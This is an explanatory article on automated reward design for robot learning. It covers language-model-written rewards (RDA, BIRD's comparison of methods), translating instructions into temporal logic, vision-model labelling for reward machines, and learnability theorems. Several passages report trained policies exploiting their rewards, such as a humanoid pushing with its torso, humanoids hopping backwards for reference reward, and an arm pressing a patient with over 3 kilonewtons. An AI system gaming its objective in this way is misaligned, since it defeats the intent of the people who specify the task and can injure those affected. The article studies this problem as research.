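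In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw or kicked the package there. With RDA's, it at first leaned on the package with its torso. The model scored this 0.5 on the subtask of placing both hands on the package, and rewrote the subtask to require lasting contact with both. It then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package forward by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so pushing with the torso alone no longer earned that reward. RDA's humanoid had delivered the package every time since the first rounds, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the revisions. Eureka's policy scored 0.28.

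| Reward | Tabletop tasks: follows instruction | Tabletop tasks: succeeds | Humanoid tasks: follows instruction | Humanoid tasks: succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

For hand-written rewards on the humanoid tasks, the paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 instead, but the order is the same. On these tasks, RDA was somewhat less successful but produced behaviour closer to the instruction. However, one vision-language model, GPT-4.1, scored how well the behaviour followed the instruction, and another, GPT-5, did the judging inside RDA. If both models miss the same faults, the comparison favours RDA. The method also works less well when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it.

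### BIRD compares the methods on equal terms

Each of these teams reports some advantage over Eureka, but they used different language models, tasks and learning algorithms. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark, BIRD, to remove these differences. BIRD expresses 14 published methods as configurations of one program. Each configuration is a short file that states, for example, how many rewards to write per round, what feedback to return and how to pick the winner. Methods that make the same choice run the same code for it, so differences in details such as how to break ties can't decide the comparison. The 14 methods include a simplified version of the exhaustive search that Singh, Lewis and Barto ran on their hungry and thirsty agent.

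The BIRD researchers compared six of the methods: Eureka, RF-Agent, RDA, REvolve, R\* and CARD. R\* splices terms from one reward into another and refits the numbers, and CARD writes a single reward per round. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search took 40 training runs (five rounds of eight candidates), except CARD's, which took four. The 21 tasks were ten Meta-World manipulation tasks, five MuJoCo tasks with simple simulated bodies, four Assistax tasks in which a robot arm cares for a patient, and two HumanoidBench tasks.

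REvolve did best on three of the suites and came behind RDA on HumanoidBench. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than its tenfold smaller budget would suggest. None of the other methods was consistently and clearly better than another, and RF-Agent's advantage over Eureka did not reappear. The equal budget may partly explain this, because it cut RF-Agent's search from 11 rounds to five, which left the tree search few earlier results to guide it. RF-Agent's lead also shrank in Gao and colleagues' own results when the language model was stronger, which suggests that a much stronger model would reduce it further.

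### Thirty design choices, of which four clearly helped

BIRD can also switch a single choice on or off. The researchers did this for 30 choices, some from published methods and some of their own, adding each one to whichever of Eureka, RDA and CARD could use it. They used nine tasks and five searches per combination. Only four choices clearly helped:

| Choice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | Judges a reward by the saved policy that earned the most under that reward, instead of the last one |
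| Summarised feedback | Gives the language model a summary of the results |
| Success as the score | Ranks candidates by task success |
| Four-turn history | Shows the language model the last four turns of the conversation |

With 30 choices and 95% confidence intervals, chance would make about one useless choice look helpful, so one of the four apparent benefits may not be real. More surprisingly, the choices without a clear benefit include showing the model the environment's source code, giving it tips on reward engineering, and reporting the value of each reward term separately, which had mattered so much in Eureka. The language models may account for the difference, since GPT-4 in 2023 probably needed help that Claude Opus 5 doesn't, but the BIRD researchers couldn't test this because they didn't vary the model.

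They then looked for a better method by combining simple choices. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that existing methods had not mastered. They stopped when one led RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. This recipe, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

- The language model writes down its design idea before the code.
- The search judges each reward by its best checkpoint.
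- The video judge gives two continuous scores.
- The judge sees numerical data on the robot's state as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it beats it.

A second recipe, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's hand-written reward (the reference reward) instead of the video judge's score.

ERA-S came first and ERA-U second in the overall ranking across the 21 tasks, and both kept their places when the researchers excluded every task used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. Every method solved one task perfectly, and older methods had the highest average on seven of the other 20. Both recipes start each new training run from the best policy so far, as RDA does, so their final policies may have had up to five times as much training as those of methods that start from scratch. This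 choice showed no clear benefit when tested on its own, so it probably doesn't explain the whole lead. The researchers present the recipes as evidence that a small search over simple choices can achieve a lot, and they expect further search to find better recipes.

### What forty training runs buy

Later rounds of revision brought diminishing returns in BIRD. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums. The first draft sets the terms, and later rounds mostly change the coefficients, as a human designer does when tuning the reward weights for a parcel robot.

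Their measurements of the distance between rewards fit this account. They used EPIC, which removes differences due to potential-based shaping and is 0 for rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On Meta-World, the rewards written by Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 away from the reference reward, although the language model never saw it. Over five rounds, the average distance grew slightly for every method. Among 40 combinations of method and task, it fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Distance also had almost no relation to the task metric, so the later rounds improved the agent without making its reward more like the human-written reference. The small initial distance shows that the model can write a sensible reward on its first attempt, though it may have partly memorised these public benchmarks.

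Feedback still helps on hard tasks. The researchers split 16 of Eureka's candidates into rounds in different ways, from a single round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made no difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, but the single round did worst on three harder ones.

A machine therefore does the trial and error instead of a person, but the number of training runs has not gone down. Whether that matters depends on how fast the simulator is. BIRD's total computing time works out to about 24 hours on one high-end GPU per humanoid search and about seven and a half hours per assistive search. This is less than the two days to a week that an expert spent on the rewards for the ANYmal robot. But in a commercial game that produces five samples a second, 40 consecutive runs of a million steps each would take about three months.

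### Humanoids that hop backwards

The main objection to these methods is about how the winning policies behave. Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the agent completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour was (how closely it matched what they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

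| Suite | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, where the robot has to walk or crawl, nine of the 67 policies reached more than 75% of the reference reward's success level, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. On Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point the arm pressed on the patient with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. None of the methods, including ERA-U and ERA-S, was consistently both successful and natural on these two suites.

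Only two people rated the results, both from the research team, and they agreed much less on naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than on completion (0.83). The humanoid result hardly depends on fine distinctions, though, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings there were the lowest possible. A non-expert can also see that no patient should be pressed that hard.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces the problem to task descriptions, which usually state what to achieve but leave out most of how to achieve it. The paper hypothesizes that stronger search will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback, but it doesn't measure the gap for searches of different strength.

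Defenders of the approach can point out that people wrote the reference rewards. The researchers scripted two humanoid policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. A search that ranks candidates by such a measure will find the measure's loopholes, whoever writes the reward code. All the rated clips came from automated methods, so the ratings can't show that hand-written rewards would have produced better behaviour, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments hand-written rewards produced worse behaviour.

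This defence doesn't cover RDA and ERA-U, which had no access to the reference reward and still produced unnatural behaviour. Both depend on a video judge. In BIRD's results, such a judge's scores for poor policies were about as close to the benchmark's as human ratings were, but its average error almost doubled for good policies, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is therefore least reliable late in a search, when it has to distinguish a good policy from a better one. Video also doesn't show some faults, such as a force of 3 kilonewtons, which can look like a gentle touch.

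A better argument for these methods is that they accept corrections in plain words. Ma and colleagues had a person comment on the humanoid's gait instead of relying on the metric. The resulting runner was slightly slower but steadier, and most of 20 outside viewers preferred it to the one with the best automatic reward. A hospital engineer could tell the model to limit the force on the patient's arm and show the judge the force readings. But someone first has to notice that force matters. In the BIRD study, the video judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips.

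## Turning the sentence into a specification and tying its words to the world

A compiler can turn a formula into a reward without searching for weights, but someone still has to write the formula and the labelling function that reports which propositions are true. Critics of formal methods object that this only moves the hard work elsewhere. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) partly agree in *RM-VLM*, where they count both jobs as manual engineering that reward machines usually require. Language models now do much of the work of translating requirements into formulas. Models that accept images have begun to do the labelling, which researchers also call grounding because it ties the words of a requirement to what the sensors register.

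### Four readings of one instruction

"Fetch the parcel, then take it to the door" seems clear. Yet a translator has to decide whether the robot may pass the door before it has the parcel, whether it must still hold the parcel when it arrives, and whether it may put the parcel down on the way. Let *parcel* mean that the robot holds the parcel, and *at door* that the robot is at the door, with or without it. All four formulas below accept a robot that fetches the parcel and carries it straight to the door. They differ on three other runs. (The wet area is left aside here.)

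| Formula | Passes the door empty-handed, then fetches and delivers | Drops the parcel and drives to the door alone | Sets the parcel down on the way, picks it up again and delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually (parcel and eventually at door) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| eventually (parcel and at door) | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| ((not at door) until parcel) and eventually (parcel and at door) | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
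| (not parcel) until (parcel until (parcel and at door)) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The first formula follows the wording most literally. The reward machine built earlier for this robot matches the second formula, which most employers would probably choose. But the owner of a fragile parcel might want the fourth, and the sentence doesn't rule it out.

### How often people write the wrong formula

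Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a research talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed it. The study tested two groups of students from an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had met the logic before. When translating English into formulas, both student groups got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers got 28% wrong. Translating formulas into English was easier, with error rates of 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers.

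The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". An engineer who writes "not wet" instead of "always not wet" only forbids the parcel robot from starting in the wet area. When reading formulas, many participants forgot that "*p* until *q*" requires *q* to happen at some point. A robot that stays dry but never fetches anything would seem to them to satisfy "(not wet) until parcel". Nine of the 11 students in the smaller group made this mistake.

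Some of the errors came from ambiguity in the English rather than from the logic. In the larger student group, 18 answers were correct for a reading that the researchers hadn't intended. "Blue will turn on", for example, may or may not imply that the blue light is off at first.

### Translation with a grammar

English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, trained two small language models to do the translation. Their method, GraFT, works in three steps:

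1. The first model gives every word a number, which is 0 if the word belongs to no proposition and otherwise identifies the proposition. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", "asset" and "it" get the same number, and so do "24th avenue" and "there".
2. The second model translates the sentence, with placeholders for the propositions, one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, a program uses the grammar of temporal logic to rule out everything that can't come next. This leaves at most 20 choices out of about 32,000.
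3. The program puts the propositions back in place of the placeholders.

The same restriction applies during training, so the model doesn't have to learn which symbols are impossible. The output is always a well-formed formula, though it may be the wrong one.

The table shows the share of correct translations on three public collections of commands. The second column is for the better of two earlier methods that prompt GPT-4o mini without training it.

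| Collection | Prompted GPT-4o mini | GraFT, 500 training examples | GraFT, 2,000 training examples | GraFT, trained only on the other two collections | Distinct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 78.6% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 63.2% | 39 |
| GLTL | 74.4% | 91.5% | 99.8% | 41.1% | 188 |
| Navigation | 71.6% | 85.0% | 99.1% | 21.2% | 142 |

The last two columns give reason to doubt that 2,000 examples are enough to solve the problem. Each collection has thousands of sentences but fewer than 200 different formulas, so a trained model mostly has to recognise which familiar pattern a sentence fits. Accuracy drops sharply on a collection that the model hasn't trained on, which is the situation an engineer with a new robot faces.

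A correct translation can also leave a good deal unsettled. English and colleagues give the example "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room", which becomes

eventually (red_room and eventually green_room)

The formula doesn't mention the box. If the labelling function makes *green_room* true when the box is in the green room, the robot has to push the box there, but if the label depends on the robot's position, the robot can leave the box behind.

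### Can people check a formula?

Language models still make mistakes in translation, so *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) holds that the task requires accurate human supervision. Two experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggest that such supervision is hard to get.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, showed 62 people maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with a formula that restricted how the blue team could move. Participants had to judge whether every run that satisfied the formula would win the game, whether some of these runs would lose, or whether no run could satisfy the formula. On average they were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

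Participants tended to approve formulas, so they were usually right about sound ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed a loss. Wrongly approving a formula is the worse error for reward design, because a learning agent may find the losing run that the checker overlooked. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Replacing the symbols with English words made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English version. The difficulty therefore seems to be imagining everything a formula permits, more than reading the notation.

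Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help by making people work through examples. In a similar game with only two possible answers, some participants had to draw three winning runs before they could approve a formula, or one losing run before they could reject it. For one group, software also checked that the runs satisfied the formula. Both drawing groups took about twice as long as participants who only read the formula. They answered correctly 66% of the time with drawing alone and 67% with the software, compared with 62% for reading alone, but these differences weren't significant.

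Three winning runs do not rule out a losing one, so the exercise may even have reassured people. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could do this search and show the user runs that only just satisfy the formula.

Both experiments used an unfamiliar game, a single session and many novices, so an engineer who checks a formula for their own robot may do better. Reward code may be no easier to check than a formula, since practitioners in a study by Muslimani and colleagues often picked the worse of two reward functions.

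*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lets the user check the formula piece by piece. A language model returns the formula with a list that pairs each phrase of the sentence with a fragment of the formula. The user corrects a fragment, and the model translates the sentence again. A user of the parcel robot might see "take it to the door" paired with "eventually at door" and change the fragment to "eventually (parcel and at door)".

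Cosler and colleagues tested the tool on 36 sentences that five experts had written to be difficult. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, translated 16 correctly at the first attempt and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous, including "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." Its author meant that *b* must hold at the same step or the one after, while Codex's formula required *b* exactly two steps later. The researchers made the corrections themselves and knew which formula each expert had in mind. Small corrections were enough to repair most of the wrong translations, but a user would first have to notice that a fragment is wrong.

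### ARM-FM: a model writes the labelling code too

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write a reward machine together with its labelling function, the Python code that detects each event. GPT-4o works from a task description and a picture of the environment, and also writes a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft and GPT-4o revises it, for several rounds. A person can approve the result or ask for changes.

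The policy receives the instruction for the current machine state as a list of numbers, computed so that similar instructions have similar numbers. Learning to pick up a red key can then help the agent pick up a blue one.

The generated machines made several hard tasks learnable. In three grid worlds with keys and locked doors, agents trained with them earned nearly the maximum reward, while an ordinary agent, one given a bonus for exploring and a language model that chose the actions all failed. In a Minecraft-like world, where the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond, the agent with a machine consistently finished and the one without made almost no progress. On most of the robot-arm tasks, the machines led to higher success rates than a sparse reward. Another agent, trained on several grid tasks, solved a new combination of familiar steps without more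 training.

These comparisons don't isolate the quality of the translation, because the ordinary agents received no reward until the end of a task. Any sensible reward machine with intermediate rewards, including one written by hand, would have had an advantage over them. The labelling code also relies on the simulator's internal state, where it can look up, for example, whether a door in a grid world is locked. A robot with a camera would have to infer this from the image.

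### RM-VLM: from sentence to machine

Parac and colleagues' method, RM-VLM, does not need that access. It uses one openly available model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, both to write the reward machines and to label images. They tested it on twelve tasks in three simulated settings: a grid with coloured shapes; a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube; and a room with boxes and balls, seen from the agent's viewpoint.

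The model first generates a shared set of propositions from all the task descriptions for a setting. It then generates small machines for the independent parts of each task, and a program combines them into one machine. Parac and colleagues repeated this ten times per task and compared the results with machines written by experts. They counted two machines as equivalent if the same shortest sequences of labels, up to length 15, led to success in both.

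| What the model had to write | Equivalent to the expert's machine |
|---|---|
| Propositions, then the machine in parts | 114 of 120 |
| The machine in parts, with the experts' propositions | 120 of 120 |
| The whole machine at once, with the experts' propositions | 87 of 120 |

The six failures in the first row were malformed machines, for example with two conflicting transitions for the same event. Most of the failures in the last row came from three robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and a window, whose steps can be done in more than one order. The model never produced an equivalent machine for these tasks in a single attempt.

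The task descriptions were short and fairly explicit, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle." The prompt also described the setting and, where needed, its physical limits. In the test, the model interpreted such sentences as the experts did, but the results don't show how it would handle a sentence on which experts disagree.

### RM-VLM: labels from images

To label recorded runs, the researchers asked the large model about one proposition at a time, for example "Is the drawer open?" They then trained a small network to imitate the answers, because querying the large model at every step would cost too much. In the grid, 99.6% of the large model's labels were correct. Its labels for the room were about as good, but the robot arm was harder to label.

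| Proposition | Labels correct | Correct if the answer were always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Window unlocked | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Cube in drawer | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Drawer open | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window fully open | 59.0% | 63.9% |

The window labels were worse than giving the same answer every time, even though the prompt included the handle's position when the window is open and a rule that a partly open window doesn't count as open.

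If the machine took every label at face value, a single false alarm could move it to the wrong state for the rest of the run. RM-VLM therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each machine state. After each step, the new belief in state u′ is proportional to

Σ over u of b(u) · C(u, u′, L̃)

where b(u) is the old belief in state u and L̃ is the set of reported labels. The factor C is

C(u, u′, L̃) = Σ over L of P(L | u) · [δᵤ(u, L) = u′] · P(L̃ | L)

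The sum covers every set of labels L that might be true. P(L | u) is the probability of L in machine state u. The bracket is 1 if L would move the machine from u to u′ and 0 otherwise. P(L̃ | L) is the probability that the labeller reports L̃ when L is true.

Suppose the task in the grid is to reach a red object. Six of the 64 cells hold an object, and each has a colour and a shape. The labeller detects a true proposition 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time.

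| Reported labels | Weight of "not at a red object" | Weight of "at a red object" | Belief that the agent has reached red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.037 | 0.002 | 6% |
| Red and circle | 0.002 | 0.011 | 84% |

A report of "red" without a shape is probably a false alarm in an empty cell, so it barely changes the belief. The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward that the machine has given so far. If reaching red earns a reward of 1, the agent gets about 0.06 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. Knowledge of physical limits has a similar effect. If a locked drawer can't open, a report of "drawer open" barely changes the belief while the drawer is probably still locked.

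Computing the belief requires the labeller's error rates, which Parac and colleagues estimated by comparing the labeller's outputs with true labels on some of the runs. The method therefore still needs some hand labelling, but less of it.

### Success rates and the Close+Lock task

The researchers trained policies only on recorded runs and compared RM-VLM with two ways of scoring the whole task from images. In one, the vision model estimates how far the task has progressed, and in the other it classifies the task as complete or incomplete. The last column shows RM-VLM's results with true labels. All figures are average success rates over five training runs.

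| Task | Model estimates progress | Model judges completion | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit all objects, red before blue before green | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Arm: open the drawer and the window | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Arm: close both, then lock both (Close+Lock) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Arm: put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
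| Arm: put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Room: pick up the red, blue and green balls in order, never a box | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Room: pick up a ball, a box and another ball | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

RM-VLM beat both kinds of direct scoring on all twelve tasks, partly because it keeps track of what the agent has already done. For "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", a single image doesn't show whether the agent has already been to the triangle, so the vision model's progress estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the true order of the steps. Using the labels to split the run at the triangle before estimating progress raised the correlation to 0.99.

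The belief made up for many of the bad labels. On the task of opening the drawer and the window, success was 0.59 when the machine took the labels at face value and 0.98 with the belief. (The version with the belief also had extra machine states that recorded what was unlocked, so the belief alone may not deserve all the credit.)

On Close+Lock, the only task that requires the labeller to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, success fell from 0.97 with true labels to 0.53 with the labeller's. A different learning algorithm, trained on the same reward from the same faulty labels, reached 0.92, but it did worse than the first on both cube tasks. Neither algorithm is therefore better on every task, and how much labelling errors reduce success depends partly on the algorithm.

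Even rare labelling errors reduce success on a long task. In the grid, where the model's labels were nearly perfect, Parac and colleagues flipped each true label with a probability of 2%. In the six-object task, a machine that treated the resulting labels as correct ended up in a wrong state in 46% of episodes, and success dropped to 0.55, compared with 0.79 with the belief. At a 5% error rate, success was 0.16 without the belief and 0.52 with it, and a belief that assumed twice the true error rate never succeeded.

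In the grid, agents trained from scratch with RM-VLM did as well as agents trained with Ground-Compose-Reinforce, an earlier method that learns its labelling function from runs with correct labels and then treats the function's output as certain. RM-VLM did not need those labels. However, the grid is an easy test because its images are simple to label.

Parac and colleagues trained all these policies with propositions, machines and label probabilities that experts had written. They tested the generated machines separately, so no experiment ran the whole chain from a sentence to a trained policy. The chain could fail if one part's output doesn't suit the next. In the grid, for instance, the model sometimes proposed six propositions, one per object, where the experts had used three colours and two shapes. Nobody has measured how accurately the vision model would label those six.

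### Grounding as the harder half

For short, explicit instructions, grounding the words in images is now harder than translating them. The generated machines failed in 5% of attempts, always because they were malformed. A program can detect a malformed machine before training and send it back to the model, but it can't detect wrong labels this way. Parac and colleagues could tell that 41% of the window labels were wrong only because the simulator had recorded the correct ones. In a warehouse, someone would have to check the images by hand.

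In a simulator that exposes its internal state, labelling is easy, so more of the difficulty lies in translation. The remaining danger is an ambiguous sentence, for which a language model can write a machine that correctly implements the wrong reading. The experiments on checking formulas suggest that the user may well approve it.

The labels also contain some ambiguity that the formula doesn't show. The prompt for the window had to specify whether "open" includes half open. For the parcel robot, someone must decide whether one damp wheel counts as entering the wet area, and none of the four delivery formulas specifies this.

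## Whether a correct specification gives a reward that can be learned from

Even when a formula captures exactly what its writer meant and the labelling function makes no errors, the resulting reward may be one that no agent can learn from in reasonable time. For requirements without a deadline, researchers have proved that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed amount of training. Such guarantees exist for requirements with a deadline, but an agent still can't learn from the reward if it never meets the requirement by chance.

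### The "always good" example

Besides their penalty example, Littman and colleagues describe an agent that starts in a good state and has two actions. The first action keeps it there with probability p₁, and the second does so with probability p₂. The requirement is "always good".

If an action keeps the agent in the good state with probability p, an agent that repeats it is still there after n steps with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.999999, this falls to 37% after a million steps and approaches zero as n grows. The probability of satisfying "always good" is therefore 1 if p is exactly 1, and 0 for any smaller value. If one of two actions has p = 1 and the other has p slightly below 1, repeating the second instead of the first lowers the probability of success from 1 to 0.

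No fixed number of tries rules out this mistake. Suppose the agent tries each action 10,000 times, and one action fails on average once in a million tries. There is a 99% chance that the agent sees no failure and has to guess. Ten million tries would almost certainly reveal a failure of this action, but probably not of one that fails once in a billion tries.

Littman and colleagues' remedy is a temporal logic whose operators expire at random. After every good step, the requirement stays in force with probability μ. Otherwise it expires, and the agent has succeeded. Let V be the probability of success from the good state while the requirement is in force. Either the requirement expires, or it continues and the action must keep the agent in the good state:

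V = (1 − μ) + μpV, so V = (1 − μ)/(1 − μp)

(The formula printed in the paper gives an action that never fails a success probability of only 0.09 at μ = 0.9, evidently a misprint. The one above follows from the paper's own construction.)

| μ | Average time in force | V for p = 1 | V for p = 0.999 | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 | 0.991 | About 240 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1 | 0.910 | About 2,700 |
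| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.500 | About 27,000 |
| Never expires | For ever | 1 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column shows how many times the agent must try an action whose V is below 0.9 to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. Two nearly identical actions now have nearly identical values, so a small error in estimating p does little harm. But at μ = 0.9 the agent learns to stay good for ten steps on average, which is much less than "always". A larger μ comes closer to the original requirement but takes more trials.

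An "until" requirement fails if it expires before it is met, so expiry favours finishing sooner, as discounting does. If the parcel robot's requirement has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, the robot again prefers the slippery short cut, which has a value of 0.74, to the dry route, which has a value of 0.68.

### The general results and their conditions

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if it finds a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the problem. The number must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the engineer doesn't know them and so couldn't tell when to stop training.

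Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a temporal-logic formula allows such a guarantee in every environment if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Eventually at the door" is not finitary, since a robot that hasn't arrived may still do so. Neither is "always dry", since a dry robot may still get wet.

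Their proof uses a pair of environments that look alike. Imagine the parcel robot at a shutter with two buttons. Most presses do nothing, but with probability p one button opens the shutter and the other locks it for good. Until the robot has seen either happen, it cannot tell the buttons apart, and any policy it chooses can be nearly optimal for at most one of the two possible arrangements. The chance of seeing nothing in N presses is (1 − p)^N, so in one of the arrangements the robot fails with probability at least half of that. Keeping this below δ requires

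N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

For δ = 10%, that is 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Yang and colleagues show that every formula that isn't finitary has a similar pair of environments. A better simulator doesn't help, because the proof also covers algorithms that can sample any state and action at will. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on a two-action problem of this kind, and the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

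Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that "always" requirements allow no PAC algorithm. They are also the source of the theorem that no discounted reward can replace "eventually" or "always" in every environment. An example from Jothimurugan and colleagues puts numbers on it. An agent can take a gamble that reaches the goal immediately with probability one half and otherwise never, or it can wait in a place from which it moves on to the goal with probability ε at each step. Waiting is certain to succeed eventually. If the agent earns 1 for every step at the goal, waiting has the higher return only if

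γ > 1/(1 + ε)

The discount factor must exceed 0.909 for ε = 0.1 and 0.999 for ε = 0.001. Alur and colleagues describe translations that work for any temporal-logic formula once the discount factor is close enough to 1, but the threshold again depends on the unknown probabilities. Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward solves the translation problem for "eventually" and "always", but not the learning problem, because a tiny change in the probabilities can still reverse which policy is best.

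Engineers can avoid these results by assuming more about the environment. If they know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 3,000 tries without a failure are good evidence that an action never fails. They can also change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that a guarantee exists for every uniformly continuous objective. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any desired precision, some fixed number of early steps determines a run's score to that precision. The expiring "always" is uniformly continuous because it has almost certainly expired after enough steps.

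### What changes when the task has a deadline

If the robot at the shutter is limited to 200 presses and p is 0.001, the right button opens the shutter in time with a probability of 18%. If p is one in a million, the probability is 0.02%. The robot still can't identify the right button in the second case, but choosing the wrong one now barely lowers its chance of success. The negative results don't apply to finitary formulas because an event too rare to notice in training is also too unlikely to happen before the deadline to make much difference.

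Most tasks that engineers train robots to do have a time limit, so the PAC impossibility proofs are a weak objection to compiling rewards for them. The proofs also give no reason to prefer hand-written rewards, because the limit comes from the requirement itself. An engineer who wants a robot to stay dry for ever faces the same limit however they write the reward.

The guarantee for finitary formulas, however, covers only problems with a finite set of states and does not extend to neural networks. The number of samples needed may also be far too large in practice. The reward that makes the translation exact is very sparse, since it is a single 1 at the deadline.

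Jothimurugan and colleagues add that learners tend to be short-sighted. In their warehouse example, a robot must visit either of two corners and then a room, but only one corner has a direct way to the room. A robot that first learns to reach the other corner may get stuck there. Their method, DIRL, turns the specification into a graph whose vertices are regions and whose edges are legs of the journey, each with its own safety condition. It trains a separate policy for each leg and picks the route whose legs have the highest product of success rates. DIRL works well on long tasks but doesn't guarantee the best policy.

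### AutoSpec: repairing a specification that is too coarse

DIRL depends on how whoever writes the specification draws the regions. If the "middle room" contains a pit with no way out, a robot in the pit has completed the leg to the middle room but can't begin the next one. The specification is correct, since falling into the pit never counts as completing the whole task, but it doesn't steer the robot away from the pit.

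*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which repairs such specifications during training. When the success rate of a leg stays below a threshold, AutoSpec collects runs of the trained policy and tries four procedures in order. The researchers built a small test for each kind of fault and ran SeqRefine, one of the four procedures, on two of these tests.

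| Procedure | What it changes | Fault in the test | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target | Shrinks the target to the part that runs have reached | Part of the goal is a trap | 15%, 85% |
| SeqRefine, safety | Removes the area where runs failed from the safe region | The shortest way is a dangerous passage | 30%, 75% |
| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs | The route is too long for one policy | 20%, 90% |
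| PastRefine | Keeps the starting states on the successful side of a dividing plane | Some starting states are dead ends | 40%, 80% |
| OrRefine | Adds a detour through another region that leads to the target | The direct way is blocked | 0%, succeeds by the detour |

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. A smaller target lies inside the old one, a run through a new waypoint still travels from the old start to the old target within the safe region, and a detour must stay within the safe region of the leg it replaces. The converse doesn't hold, so a refinement may exclude good runs. For instance, AutoSpec draws the smallest convex shape around the points where runs failed, and that shape may cover a usable corridor. The proof also doesn't cover requirements that the author forgot to include in the original specification.

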